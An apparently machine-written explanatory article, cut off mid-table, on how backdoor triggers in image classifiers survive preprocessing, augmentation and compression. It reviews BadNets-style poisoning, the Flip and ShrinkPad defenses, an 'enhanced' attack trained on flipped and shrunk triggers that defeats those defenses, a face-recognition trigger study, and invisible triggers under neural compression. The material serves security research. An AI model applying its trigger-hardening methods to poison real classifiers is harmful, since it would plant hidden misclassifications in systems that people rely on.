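# How Image Backdoor Triggers Survive Preprocessing, Augmentation and Compression

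## How a backdoor works and where its trigger can be damaged

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A backdoor, which some authors call a "Trojan", is behavior that an attacker plants in the model during training. The model labels ordinary pictures as it should, but returns a label the attacker chose whenever a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack. Its motivating example was a street-sign classifier for self-driving cars that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign has a particular sticker on it.

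A backdoor activates only if the model can still detect the trigger in the image it receives, and images are usually altered before they reach the model. Cameras and websites compress them, training code randomly crops and flips them, and other software resizes them to the network's input size. These operations alter the trigger's pixels along with the rest of the image. How much they damage the trigger depends on the trigger, the operation, and whether the operation is applied before or after the model learns the trigger.

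### A square that means "deer"

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, truck and deer, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. An attacker can add a black-and-white 3×3-pixel square to the bottom right corner of some training images and change their labels to "deer". *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) uses essentially this setup. Training then adjusts the network's weights as usual to lower the average error over clean and poisoned images together.

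A plain truck in this set has the label "truck", and an almost identical truck with the square has the label "deer". The easiest way for the model to fit both is to predict "deer" whenever the square is present. *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) attributes the strength of label-changing attacks to this conflict between labels, which makes the model fit the trigger very heavily. Gu and colleagues illustrate the result with one network that does the intended task, another that only detects the trigger, and a final layer that outputs the attacker's label if the trigger is detected. The user has usually specified the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a separate detector, and one set of weights has to learn both tasks.

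Researchers judge a backdoor by its clean accuracy and its attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of test images without a trigger that the model labels correctly. It has to stay close to that of an honestly trained model, or the user will reject the model after testing it on held-out pictures. Those pictures contain no triggers, so, as Gu and colleagues point out, this test cannot by itself expose the backdoor. ASR is the share of triggered test images, from classes other than the target, that the model assigns to the target label. If the target is "deer", pictures of real deer are left out because a model without a backdoor would also label them "deer". If an experimenter includes them, a ten-class model with no backdoor already scores about 10%, so an ASR of 10 or 12% may mean that the backdoor has not survived.

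The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger, but the set used as the base varies. Li and colleagues poisoned 25% of the whole training set with their square. For another attack in the same paper, they poisoned 25% of the target class only, which in CIFAR-10 is 1,250 of 5,000 images, or 2.5% of the whole training set. Gu and colleagues add triggered copies to the full clean set, so a 10% rate by their count means that about 9% of the resulting training images carry the trigger.

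A truck labeled "deer" looks wrong to anyone who opens the file. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Madry, 2019) avoids this problem with a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned training image keeps its correct label. To target the class "deer", the attacker puts the trigger only on real deer. But a network can recognize these images by the deer itself, so it may not learn the trigger. The attacker therefore first alters the images slightly to make them harder to classify, which leaves the trigger as the more dependable cue. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022) describes a version in which the attacker uses a second, stand-in network and chooses the alterations that maximize its error, within a fixed limit on how far the image may change. At test time the trigger goes on images of any class, as before. A clean-label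 attack thus has to deliver both the trigger and the alterations to the training program, and both are easily damaged.

### The stamping formula, and how to measure stealth

Li and colleagues write the step that puts a trigger on a picture as

x_p = (1 − α) ⊗ x + α ⊗ t

where x is the clean picture, t the trigger, x_p the poisoned picture, and ⊗ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask α holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel and color channel. For the opaque square, α is 1 on nine pixels and 0 everywhere else. A blended trigger uses a smaller α and shows through like a watermark: at α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a trigger pixel of 255 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131.

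Rearranging the formula shows that the trigger changes the picture by x_p − x = α ⊗ (t − x). The change depends on the picture underneath, so a white square on snow hardly changes anything. Some triggers do not fit the formula. The WaNet attack, for example, warps the whole picture very slightly, so there is no separate t to blend in. The general notation for such cases is S(x), where S is any procedure that turns a clean picture into a triggered one.

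Li and colleagues describe a trigger that occupies a definite area by its location and its appearance. Location is the position of the bottom right pixel of the smallest box that encloses the trigger, and appearance is the colors and their arrangement inside that box. Most image operations disturb one or both.

Lowering α, or spreading a small change over many pixels, makes a trigger harder to notice. Researchers measure this stealth in several ways, and the results can disagree. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, is 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the mean squared difference between clean and triggered pixel values. A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and shifting every pixel by 2 levels gives about 42 dB. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure region by region and equals 1 for identical images. In a human inspection test, experimenters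 count how often people mistake clean images for triggered ones or the reverse. Statistical detection uses a separate classifier, trained to tell triggered from clean images by features such as their frequency spectrum. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on clean images and its accuracy on triggered ones, and 50% is chance level.

A trigger that scores well on measures of appearance can still be detected. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, state that visual similarity does not establish statistical undetectability. A detector can also examine the model rather than the image. *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* lists two signs of label-changing attacks: some neurons of the backdoored network may respond with abnormally large values, and the predicted label of a triggered image may barely vary when noise is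 added to it. PSNR compares only pixels, so an image of a truck labeled "deer" can still have an excellent PSNR.

### What common operations do to a pattern

A left-right flip moves the square from the bottom right corner to the bottom left and mirrors its contents. It rearranges pixels without changing their values, so a trigger that is symmetrical about the image's vertical midline is unchanged. A crop can shift a trigger, cut off part of it or remove it. Both operations displace a faint pattern that covers the whole picture but have little effect on its texture.

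Resizing computes values for pixels that fall between the old ones. Bilinear interpolation, a common method, takes a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels. Shrinking a 32-pixel-wide picture to 28 pixels reduces a 3-pixel square trigger to about 2.6 pixels wide, so its border mixes with the background. Fine patterns can be lost entirely, as when alternating one-pixel columns of black and white are shrunk to half size and average out to an even gray.

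Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighborhood. A plain 3×3 average turns a lone white pixel (255) on black into a faint patch of nine pixels, each with a value of 28. A white 3×3 square under the same blur keeps 255 at its center but drops to 170 at the middle of each side and 113 at its corners. Gaussian blur gives nearer pixels more weight, but it also removes detail about as small as the neighborhood and softens the edges of larger shapes.

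JPEG compression works differently and takes longer to explain. CCITT (1992), the international committee that then set telegraph and telephone standards, published the specification. Most encoders begin by converting red, green and blue into one brightness component and two color components, and they store the color components at reduced resolution, so a trigger made of fine color detail has already lost something at this stage. The encoder then cuts each component into blocks of 8×8 pixels, subtracts 128 from every value so that the range is centered on zero, and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block:

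S(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ s(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

The sum runs over the block's 64 pixels s(x,y), and C is 1/√2 at zero and 1 otherwise. Each of the 64 resulting coefficients gives the strength of one wave pattern in the block. The indices u and v run from 0 to 7 and set how quickly that pattern varies horizontally and vertically. S(0,0) is eight times the block's average brightness, measured from mid-gray. Coefficients with large u or v are the high-frequency components, which represent changes from one pixel to the next.

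Every step so far is reversible except the reduction of color resolution. The encoder now deliberately discards information by dividing each coefficient S by its own step size Q(u,v) and storing only the rounded result, round(S/Q). The decoder multiplies that number by Q, as shown in a diagram in the ISO/IEC (1993) edition of the standard, and then inverts the transform. Any coefficient with a magnitude below half its step size becomes zero.

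The standard prescribes no default steps, and applications may choose their own. The textbook chapter *JPEG Still-Image Compression Standard* reproduces the standard's example tables. The first row for brightness, from low to high horizontal frequency, is 16, 11, 10, 16, 24, 40, 51, 61. The first row for color starts at 17 and reaches 99 by the fifth entry. The steps don't always increase with frequency, but they are much coarser at high frequencies because people are poor at noticing errors there.

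If a trigger brightens and darkens alternate columns of a uniform mid-gray block by 2 levels out of 255, the pattern's largest coefficient is about 14.5, at the highest horizontal frequency. With a step of 61, it rounds to zero. The three smaller coefficients (roughly 5, 3 and 3, with steps of 40, 16 and 11) also round to zero, so the decoded block is completely flat. Brightening the whole block by 2 levels instead gives the same PSNR, but it adds 16 to S(0,0), whose step is 16, so the decoder restores the change exactly.

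Real pictures have detail of their own, and their coefficients are added to the trigger's before rounding. Suppose the rounding step is 61 and the trigger contributes 12. If the picture's coefficient is 0, the sum rounds to 0 and the trigger vanishes. If the picture's coefficient is 25, it would round to 0 alone, but with the trigger it becomes 37, which rounds up to 61, so compression makes the trigger about five times stronger. The same trigger can therefore survive in some pictures and disappear from others. This is a problem for an attacker who needs the trigger to look alike in every picture, and it is one reason to expect compression to disrupt invisible triggers made of faint, fine detail.

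Most JPEG software lets the user set a quality factor from 1 to 100, which scales the step sizes. In the Independent JPEG Group's widely used library, a quality of 50 leaves the example tables unchanged, 75 halves the steps and 25 doubles them. Saving a picture a second time rounds it again. If someone has cropped it in between, the 8×8 grid may shift, so the rounding acts on different blocks.

### Transformation robustness

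To put a number on survival, Li and colleagues define the transformation robustness of an attack S under an operation T as the attack success rate after T:

R_T(S) = Pr[ C(T(S(x))) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ]

R_T(S) is the probability that the classifier C outputs the target label for a test picture x after the trigger is stamped on it and the operation T is applied. The picture's true class y is not the target. If T does nothing, R_T(S) is the ordinary ASR.

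T acts on the entire image, since a defender who does not know the trigger cannot single it out. T may be random, as with a random crop, and it may be a chain of operations. The order of a chain matters because JPEG compression followed by shrinking gives different pixels from shrinking followed by JPEG compression. Any report of R_T(S) should also give the clean accuracy under the same T, because blurring images until they are unrecognizable would defeat most triggers but also ruin clean accuracy.

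The formula applies T after the classifier C has finished training, so the definition covers only damage at test time. A picture can also lose its trigger well before then.

### Three points of damage

The trigger can first be damaged during storage or transmission, before training. In the process Li, Chen and Chen describe, the attacker makes the poisoned pictures, an encoder compresses them, and the files are sent to the victim, who decompresses them and trains on them. If the trigger is lost along the way, the network trains on mislabeled pictures that share no feature it could associate with the label "deer", and it may never learn a backdoor. In that case, even an intact trigger on a test image will have no effect, because the model has not learned to associate it with the label.

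The attacker controls only part of this step. In the setting of Li and colleagues (2026), the attacker runs the sender's encoder and may configure or modify it, as long as it produces valid files that an ordinary decoder can open. The attacker cannot change the victim's decoder, training procedure or architecture. A website that re-encodes every upload would also remove much of the attacker's control over the encoding.

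The next step is augmentation during training, which randomly changes the training images to help the model generalize. It can flip or crop an image, or combine two images, as mixup and CutMix do. The training program draws new random changes each time it uses an image, so the network seldom receives the same version twice. Whoever trains the model controls augmentation, so the victim controls it when the attacker only supplies data. In the outsourcing case that Gu and colleagues studied, the attacker trains the model and can change the procedure at will, including the order of its steps.

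It matters a good deal whether the trigger is added before or after random cropping. For their experiments on location and appearance, Li and colleagues (2020) applied the usual random crop before stamping the square, so it always sat in the same spot. An attacker who only hands over finished files cannot do this, because the victim crops them later. The standard recipe for CIFAR-10 pads the image by 4 pixels on each side and cuts out a random 32×32 window, which gives 81 possible windows. If a 3×3 square is already in the bottom right corner, only one window leaves it exactly where it was. Twenty-five keep it whole, and 32 remove it completely.

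The last chance to damage the trigger comes when the test image is preprocessed before reaching the model. The model's operator decides whether to resize, compress or filter the image, but the trigger can also change for other reasons. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons why the trigger at test time may differ from the one in training, including the user's preprocessing, compression in transmission and, for photographed objects, lighting, perspective and distance. The attacker controls only the image that goes in. An operator can also transform the image x to damage the trigger, then classify the result, T(x). This requires no access to the model's weights, so someone who rents a classifier through another company's interface can do it too.

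A result at one of these points does not show what would happen at the others, because the attack depends on how closely the trigger the model receives matches the one it learned. For example, a JPEG setting might defeat a trigger at test time because the model learned the intact pattern and then received a damaged one. That result does not show what would happen if the training images were compressed in the same way. The model might learn the damaged pattern, and compression at test time would then do little harm to the attack. Or compression might leave no pattern to learn, and the attack would fail even on uncompressed test images.

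The effect of random crops during training is just as hard to predict from a test-time figure. The crops remove the corner square from about two fifths of the poisoned images in each pass over the data, which weakens the poisoning. But they also present the square in many positions, which may make the network less sensitive to where it appears.

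## Visible triggers that are moved, recolored, flipped or shrunk

Most backdoor experiments put exactly the same trigger on the test images as on the training images, which *Lilith* (2026) still describes as the conventional way to evaluate an attack. In practice, the two triggers rarely match exactly. Two studies from 2020 measured how much a visible trigger can differ from the training version and still work. One used a tiny square on CIFAR-10 images, and the other used a patterned patch on photographs of faces.

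### Moving and recoloring the square

Li and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10 with the 3×3 corner square on 25% of the training images. For the first tests, each pixel in the square was either 0 (black) or 128 (mid-gray). After training, the researchers changed only the square on the test images.

Moving the square by 2 or 3 pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%. The likely reason is that the experimenters stamped the square after the random crop, so it always appeared in the corner during training. Although a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, this one could learn the nearby image border as part of the pattern, because no training image showed the square away from it.

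In the second test, Li and colleagues left the square in its corner and varied its gray pixels from 0 to 255. Darkening them made the ASR fall steeply, while brightening them did not lower it. At 0 the whole square is black, so its pattern disappears. At 255 the difference between its light and dark pixels is twice what it was in training. Li and colleagues drew only a modest conclusion from this, since a trigger's appearance can change in many more ways than one curve can show.

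Changing the colors of the whole image had much less effect on the ASR. One test on ResNet-34, now with a black-and-white square as the trigger, added Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by an independent random amount. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 (on the 0–255 scale) cut clean accuracy to 36.4% but left the ASR at 100%. The opaque square's ASR also stayed at 100% under random shifts of hue, contrast, brightness and saturation, at every strength tested. The lowest ASR for any attack was 92.6%, for a clean-label attack under the strongest brightness shift.

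This is consistent with the darkening test, because the brightness shifts never removed as much of the square's contrast as that test could. The darkening test changed only the square, and its light pixels could go all the way to black. The brightness shift multiplies the whole image by a random factor, which at the strongest setting lies between 0.6 and 1.4. A white pixel therefore drops to 153 at worst, its surroundings darken with it, and half of the random factors brighten the image instead.

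### Flip and ShrinkPad

Li and colleagues then proposed two ways for a defender to shift an unknown trigger by transforming the whole image before classification. Flip mirrors the image left to right. ShrinkPad shrinks the image by a few pixels with bilinear interpolation, then randomly pads it with black pixels back to its original size.

With a shrinking size of 4, a CIFAR-10 image becomes 28×28 pixels and can sit in 25 positions inside the 32×32 frame. If every position is equally likely, the square stays in the corner of the frame 1 time in 25. Otherwise it moves left, up or both, by up to 4 pixels. The earlier test showed that 2 or 3 pixels can be enough.

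They tested both defenses on three attacks that all had "deer" as the target. The BadNets attack used an opaque black-and-white square. The blended attack used the same square at α = 0.2, on 20% of all training images. The label-consistent attack, a clean-label attack, used a different, symmetrical trigger at α = 0.25 on 25% of the deer images. All figures below are percentages, except the number after "ShrinkPad", which is the shrinking size in pixels.

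| Network | Attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, Flip | ASR, ShrinkPad-2 | ASR, ShrinkPad-4 | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | BadNets | 100 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| VGG-19 | Blended | 100 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 | 91.5 | 88.3 |
| VGG-19 | Label-consistent | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 | 91.3 | 87.5 |
| ResNet-34 | BadNets | 100 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 1.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
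| ResNet-34 | Blended | 100 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 1.8 | 93.1 | 90.6 |
| ResNet-34 | Label-consistent | 98.7 | 98.8 | 24.2 | 4.8 | 93.1 | 89.9 |

An ASR of 1.6% is about as low as it can go. The network's clean accuracy is 87.6%, so it mislabels 12.4% of ordinary images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the network would label about 1.4% of non-deer images "deer" even without a backdoor.

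ShrinkPad-2 was much weaker. It allows only nine positions, one of which leaves the square in the corner. If that position always activated the backdoor, it would account for about 11 points of ASR. The rest presumably comes from one-pixel shifts, which sometimes still activate the backdoor.

Flip failed completely against the label-consistent attack because that attack's trigger is symmetrical, so mirroring leaves it unchanged. Flipping a truck image that contains the trigger gives the same picture as adding the trigger to a flipped truck image, or T(S(x)) = S(T(x)). An attacker who expects a particular operation can therefore choose a trigger that the operation leaves unchanged, at least when the operation is as simple as a flip. No trigger would obviously stay unchanged under ShrinkPad, which changes the trigger's size and moves it to a random position.

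Both defenses take almost no time to run. Li and colleagues compared them with Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's weights and then remove the backdoor. Neural Cleanse took about 30,000 seconds on VGG-19 and 80,000 on ResNet-34. It reduced the BadNets ASR on VGG-19 to 0.6%, but clean accuracy fell to 83.3%, lower than under ShrinkPad-4. Fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that seem irrelevant to ordinary images, had a similar ASR of 0.7% and a higher clean accuracy of 91.3%. But it requires permission to alter the model, which the customer of a rented classifier doesn't have.

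They also tested a "universal perturbation", a trigger with no compact shape, computed from a clean model to disturb the classification of many different images. Neural Cleanse left this attack's success rate at 100% on both networks. Flip reduced it to 3.6% on VGG-19 and 0.7% on ResNet-34, and ShrinkPad-4 reduced it to 12.4% and 6.2%, respectively. Sensitivity to position is therefore not limited to small squares in corners.

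The excellent results for Flip and ShrinkPad depend on the square staying in one corner throughout training. If a victim cropped and flipped images that were already poisoned, the network would probably learn to accept a displaced trigger without any effort by the attacker.

Later tests of ShrinkPad were less favorable. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) used a 6×6 trigger on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-34. ShrinkPad lowered the ASR only from 100% to 49.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 69.9%. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic-sign photographs, clean accuracy under the same attack fell from 94.7% to 9.1%. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) tested a 7×7 trigger on CIFAR-10. ShrinkPad lowered the ASR from 98.99% to 9.42%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.31% to 70.37%.

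Size must matter to some degree. A 3×3 square that moves 4 pixels no longer overlaps its old place, while a 6×6 square that moves 4 pixels both left and up still covers four of its old pixels. But the 7×7 trigger did worse than the 6×6 one, so size cannot be the whole explanation. The clean accuracies suggest that training augmentation also matters. ShrinkPad lowered the clean accuracy of the 2020 networks by at most 4.3 points, against 12 and 25 points in the two later tests on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues had trained the 2020 networks on images padded by 4 pixels and then cropped, so the training data already included off-center objects with a strip of border, much like the images ShrinkPad produces. A network trained without such images would make more mistakes on any shrunken and padded image, with or without a trigger.

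*Kill it with FIRE* (2026) also found that ShrinkPad was fast, at roughly 3–5 milliseconds per image, but that how many triggered images the model then labeled correctly varied widely across attacks and datasets. Defenders can't simply increase the padding, because in *REFINE* (2025) wider padding lowered the ASR of the BadNets attack further but also reduced clean accuracy.

### Training on transformed triggers

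The attacker has an obvious reply, and Li and colleagues tested it in the same paper. If the defense works because the network has learned the trigger in one place and at one size, the attacker can teach it the trigger in many places and sizes. Their enhanced attack flips each poisoned image at random and then applies ShrinkPad with a random shrinking size of up to 4 pixels. Training minimizes

E_θ [ average loss of C over D_benign ∪ T_θ(D_poisoned) ]

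where D_benign and D_poisoned are the two parts of the training set, and θ stands for the random choices (whether to flip, how much to shrink, where to place the result). E_θ is the average over those choices. Computing it exactly would mean training on every possible version of every poisoned image, so they drew one random version at a time. The table gives the ASR of the enhanced attacks in percent.

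| Network | Enhanced attack | No defense | Flip | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | Blended | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 | 98.7 |
| VGG-19 | Label-consistent | 86.0 | 86.3 | 97.2 | 90.9 |
| ResNet-34 | BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-34 | Blended | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-34 | Label-consistent | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 98.7 |

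The defense that had cut the opaque square's success rate to 1.6% no longer had any effect. Only the label-consistent attack became weaker on untransformed test images, dropping from 95.6% to 86.0% on VGG-19. Li and colleagues attribute this to the number of poisoned images, which was 1,250 for this attack and 12,500 for BadNets. Shrinking by 0 to 4 whole pixels allows 55 combinations of size and position (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25), so 1,250 images provide few examples of each. Training may also have included too few triggers at their original size, since most random draws shrink the image. That would explain why this attack succeeded more often under ShrinkPad than with no defense.

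These figures could not be trusted without a control for the black border that ShrinkPad adds. If only the poisoned images had borders during training, every border would appear with the label "deer", and the network could learn the border as a second trigger. At test time, the defender's use of ShrinkPad would then add a border to every image and activate the backdoor. The model would predict "deer" whether or not the square had survived, making the attack appear robust.

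To rule this out, Li and colleagues also applied the random transformations to the benign training images. Borders then appeared on correctly labeled trucks, ships and frogs and no longer indicated any class, so any remaining ASR had to come from the trigger itself. This control assumes a more powerful attacker who can also transform the clean training images, which someone who only slips poisoned files into another person's dataset cannot do. Li and colleagues also report no clean accuracy for the enhanced models in this comparison, so it is hard to tell whether a user would have noticed a problem.

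When the attacker trained the enhanced attack with shrinking sizes up to 4, the ASR stayed high as long as the defender shrank images by no more than 4 pixels, and dropped sharply beyond that. The attacker can respond by raising the maximum size used in training. This did not weaken the BadNets and blended attacks, whose ASR under ShrinkPad-4 remained about 100%. The label-consistent attack weakened as the maximum rose, again because it had too few poisoned images. Each extra pixel of shrinking lowers the defender's clean accuracy, so an attacker with plenty of poisoned data has the advantage.

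Two analyses of the networks support this account. The first used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the score of the predicted label. For the ordinary attack, the map marked the square at first, but marked the outline of the object once ShrinkPad had moved the square. For the enhanced attack, it marked the square even after the move. Li and colleagues also used 100 test images to compare which internal channels contributed most to each prediction. After ShrinkPad, the channels used for a triggered image were similar to those for a clean image in the ordinary model, and to those for a triggered image without ShrinkPad in the enhanced model.

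### Photographs of printed images

Photographing a trigger changes its position and size much as Flip and ShrinkPad do, because the camera's distance and angle vary between shots. Li and colleagues therefore expected the enhanced attack to work on photographed objects. They printed some triggered CIFAR-10 test images and photographed the prints from near and far. They also photographed triggered pictures unlike anything in the dataset. The enhanced model labeled all of them "deer", while the ordinary backdoored model gave them their true labels.

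This is weak evidence. They give neither a success rate nor the number of photographs, and they report no result for the same prints without the square, so the enhanced model may simply tend to classify photographs of paper as "deer". They also don't describe how they reduced each photograph to the 32×32 pixels the network takes, although this step determines the square's position and size. The shorter workshop version, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), focuses on the physical setting but adds no measurements. It keeps the near and far prints and leaves out the pictures from outside the dataset.

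### A face-recognition trigger under graded distortion

Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, studied a model closer to one that might control entry to a building. It was a backdoored face-recognition network that chooses among 2,622 people, which Yingqi Liu and colleagues had released in 2018 with *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. Liu and colleagues had computed the trigger, a square patch, from the clean network rather than using an arbitrary pattern, and then retrained the network on images with the patch. Pasquini and Böhme blended the patch into images at 70% strength, so the face beneath shows through faintly.

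The backdoored model correctly identified about 75% of the 2,622 people from one clean image each, 3 percentage points less than the original model. With the undistorted patch, the ASR was 89% and the model correctly identified only 10% of the images. On a second set of 1,000 images of people the network had never been trained to recognize, the ASR was close to 100% and fell more slowly under distortion.

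Their method differs from the definition of transformation robustness because they distorted the patch before putting it on an intact photograph, while Flip and ShrinkPad act on the finished image. Any change in the result comes from the trigger alone, because the face remains as recognizable as before. But the figures do not directly predict what a defender would achieve by resizing or rotating whole images.

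*Trembling triggers* rotated, resized, sheared and shifted the patch, covered parts of it, and changed its contrast, brightness, sharpness, color and opacity, each in graded steps. For most operations, the ASR fell steadily as the distortion grew. The paper shows the patch at the mildest tested setting of each operation that brought the ASR below 50%, and the distortion is visible in every case. Shifting the patch and covering parts of it limited the attack most.

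Raising the patch's contrast or opacity increased the ASR, and so did shifting it toward the center of the image. Sharpening or softening had almost no effect. Pasquini and Böhme speculate that the network's own filters can compensate for a change in sharpness because sharpening is a filter of the same kind. Shrinking the patch weakened the attack much more than enlarging it did, although both changes kept its center in the same place.

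Removing the bottom right part or the outer rim of the patch weakened the attack no more than removing the same number of pixels at random, but removing the upper left or the inner part weakened it much more. The network evidently relies on some parts of the pattern more than others. Another possible reason is that, where the patch overlaps the face, removing part of it also uncovers part of the face, which gives the network more to recognize the person by.

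### Overlap with the face

Pasquini and Böhme sorted the photographs by whether the trigger patch missed the face, touched its edge, or covered its edge and the mouth. The attack worked best when the patch missed the face, but their check on clean images suggests a reason other than the trigger being more effective on an empty background.

The faces that the patch missed were mostly small, and the original network, which had no backdoor, recognized only 54% of them, against 98% and 97% in the other two groups. The backdoored network recognized 48%. With no trigger present, it assigned 32% of these images to the attacker's target person, compared with 3% and 6% in the other groups. The retraining had apparently taught the network to output the target's name whenever its confidence was low. A good part of the ASR on these faces therefore comes from errors that the patch did not cause.

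A second model from the same release, which estimates a person's age range, had an extreme form of this problem. Its target was the range from 0 to 2 years. The ASR was below 85% with an undistorted trigger and never fell below 40%, even when the trigger was completely covered. The original age model was right only about 55% of the time, and after poisoning, almost all of its mistakes were predictions of the target range. An ASR of 40% on this model means that the trigger has no effect, so a 50% threshold is a poor test of whether the trigger has survived. The different ways of covering the trigger had nearly equal effects on this model, and shifting it toward the center did not help, so the contrasting results on the face-recognition model may be specific to that model.

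### The JPEG grid

When Pasquini and Böhme shifted the patch on the face images pixel by pixel, the ASR fell unevenly, with small peaks at multiples of 8 pixels. They had added the patch before compressing the test images with JPEG at quality 75. In its usual place, the patch's upper left corner lies one pixel to the right of and one pixel below a corner of JPEG's 8×8 block grid. They suggest that the peaks may occur because a shift of 8 pixels restores this alignment, so the blocks divide the pattern as before.

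The final compression probably doesn't explain much. When they repeated all the tests without it, the ASR changed by less than 2 percentage points in every case, usually rising slightly. With the undistorted patch it was 0.68% higher. This also rules out the possibility that the network had learned to detect compression artifacts along the edge of the patch instead of the patch itself.

The network's structure is another possible explanation, which they did not test. Networks of this kind halve their internal resolution several times. After three halvings, each cell spans 8 pixels of the image, so an 8-pixel shift moves the pattern by exactly one cell and leaves its arrangement within the cells unchanged. A 4-pixel shift would divide the pattern differently among the cells. Training and testing on images that had never been JPEG-compressed could distinguish the two explanations, but all the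 photographs in this dataset had been compressed that way.

### A printed patch in front of a webcam

The physical test in *Trembling triggers* is more careful than the one that used photographs of CIFAR-10 prints. The experimenters printed the patch at several sizes and mounted it on a stiff board with a handle. Eight volunteers held it beside their faces in front of a webcam. A red frame on the screen showed the patch's required position and size or angle, and the program took the picture once the patch filled the frame. For comparison, the experimenters digitally inserted the patch, with the same distortion, into a clean photograph of the same person.

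Printed and digital patches had similar success rates under the same distortions. The network was generally less confident with the printed ones, though the gap varied from person to person. For one volunteer, the gap appeared even with the patch in its normal position, and for another, only once the distortion was moderate.

Eight people are too few for a precise rate, but the paired test compares print with pixels while holding the position nearly constant, which the CIFAR-10 photographs do not. The steadier position also helps explain why an ordinary backdoor worked here but failed on the photographed prints. The volunteers moved the patch until it was where the program required it, whereas Li and colleagues varied the camera's distance, and their square of nine pixels left very little room for error.

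### Which operations do harm

Both studies found that moving a trigger can defeat the attack, but they differ on how reliably. On a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, a shift of 2 or 3 pixels was enough. The same fraction of a 224-pixel image, the size used in the age task, would be 14 to 21 pixels. For the face-recognition model, moving the trigger toward the center even improved the attack. How much a shift weakens the attack depends on the network's training data. The enhanced attack is the clearest example, because its training set included flipped and displaced squares and the same displacement at test time had no effect.

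Shrinking a trigger weakens it even when its position doesn't change. ShrinkPad shrinks and moves the trigger at once, so it can't separate the two effects, but Pasquini and Böhme kept the patch centered and still found that a smaller patch worked much less well. Miah and Bi also tried ten operations on 100 CIFAR-10 images under each of five attacks, some with visible and some with invisible triggers. Halving the image's size and enlarging it again, which returns everything to its original place but destroys detail, reduced the ASR most on average.

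In both studies, the attack suffered when the trigger's contrast decreased and was unharmed when it increased. Brightening the gray pixels of the CIFAR-10 square was harmless, while brightening the face patch lowered the ASR about as much as darkening it did. The square's black pixels stayed black, so lightening its gray pixels increased its contrast, and higher contrast also helped the face patch. Brightening a whole patch pushes its light areas toward pure white and reduces the differences between them.

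Noise and shifts in hue or saturation had almost no effect on the CIFAR-10 square, and sharpening and JPEG compression at quality 75 had little effect on the face patch. All of these leave a bold pattern in place, with its light and dark areas still clearly distinct. A patch blended in at 70% strength changes many pixels by far more than JPEG's rounding at quality 75 can remove.

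## Invisible triggers sent through lossy compression

The face patch in *Trembling triggers* had an advantage against JPEG compression because it was bold and the network had learned it before the compression. Li, Chen and Chen (2026) studied triggers that people do not notice and that are compressed before training. A trigger damaged by this compression may leave the network nothing to learn.

In Li, Chen and Chen's setup, the sender compresses all the training images, both poisoned and benign, before the victim trains on them. Test images go through the same codec, the matched pair of programs that compresses a picture and restores it. The main experiment uses Mbt-2018, a codec made of neural networks trained to store images in few bits. They ran it on CIFAR-10, on the traffic signs of GTSRB, and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that they sorted into eight classes by features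 such as smiling and heavy make-up. They resized every image to 64×64 pixels.

They tested three attacks with invisible triggers. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) slightly warps the whole picture. FTrojan, the attack in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021), strengthens one middle and one high frequency in the picture, by default only in its two color components. BppAttack reduces the number of color levels, so that similar shades merge. As in the original experiments, WaNet poisoned 10% of the whole training set, FTrojan 5% and BppAttack 20%. Without compression, all three attacks succeeded nearly every time; WaNet, for example, had an ASR of 99.55% on CIFAR-10.

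### What survived on CIFAR-10

The table gives the results, in percent, after compression with Mbt-2018. The last two columns show the clean accuracy of the WaNet model and of a model trained without any attack.

| Network | FTrojan ASR | BppAttack ASR | WaNet ASR | Clean accuracy, WaNet | Clean accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12.53 | 44.17 | 77.58 | 84.72 | 93.57 |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 11.05 | 16.17 | 51.25 | 86.30 | 92.93 |
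| SENet | 11.13 | 16.14 | 28.05 | 89.23 | 92.97 |
| MobileNetV2 | 10.71 | 13.07 | 16.74 | 90.35 | 92.58 |

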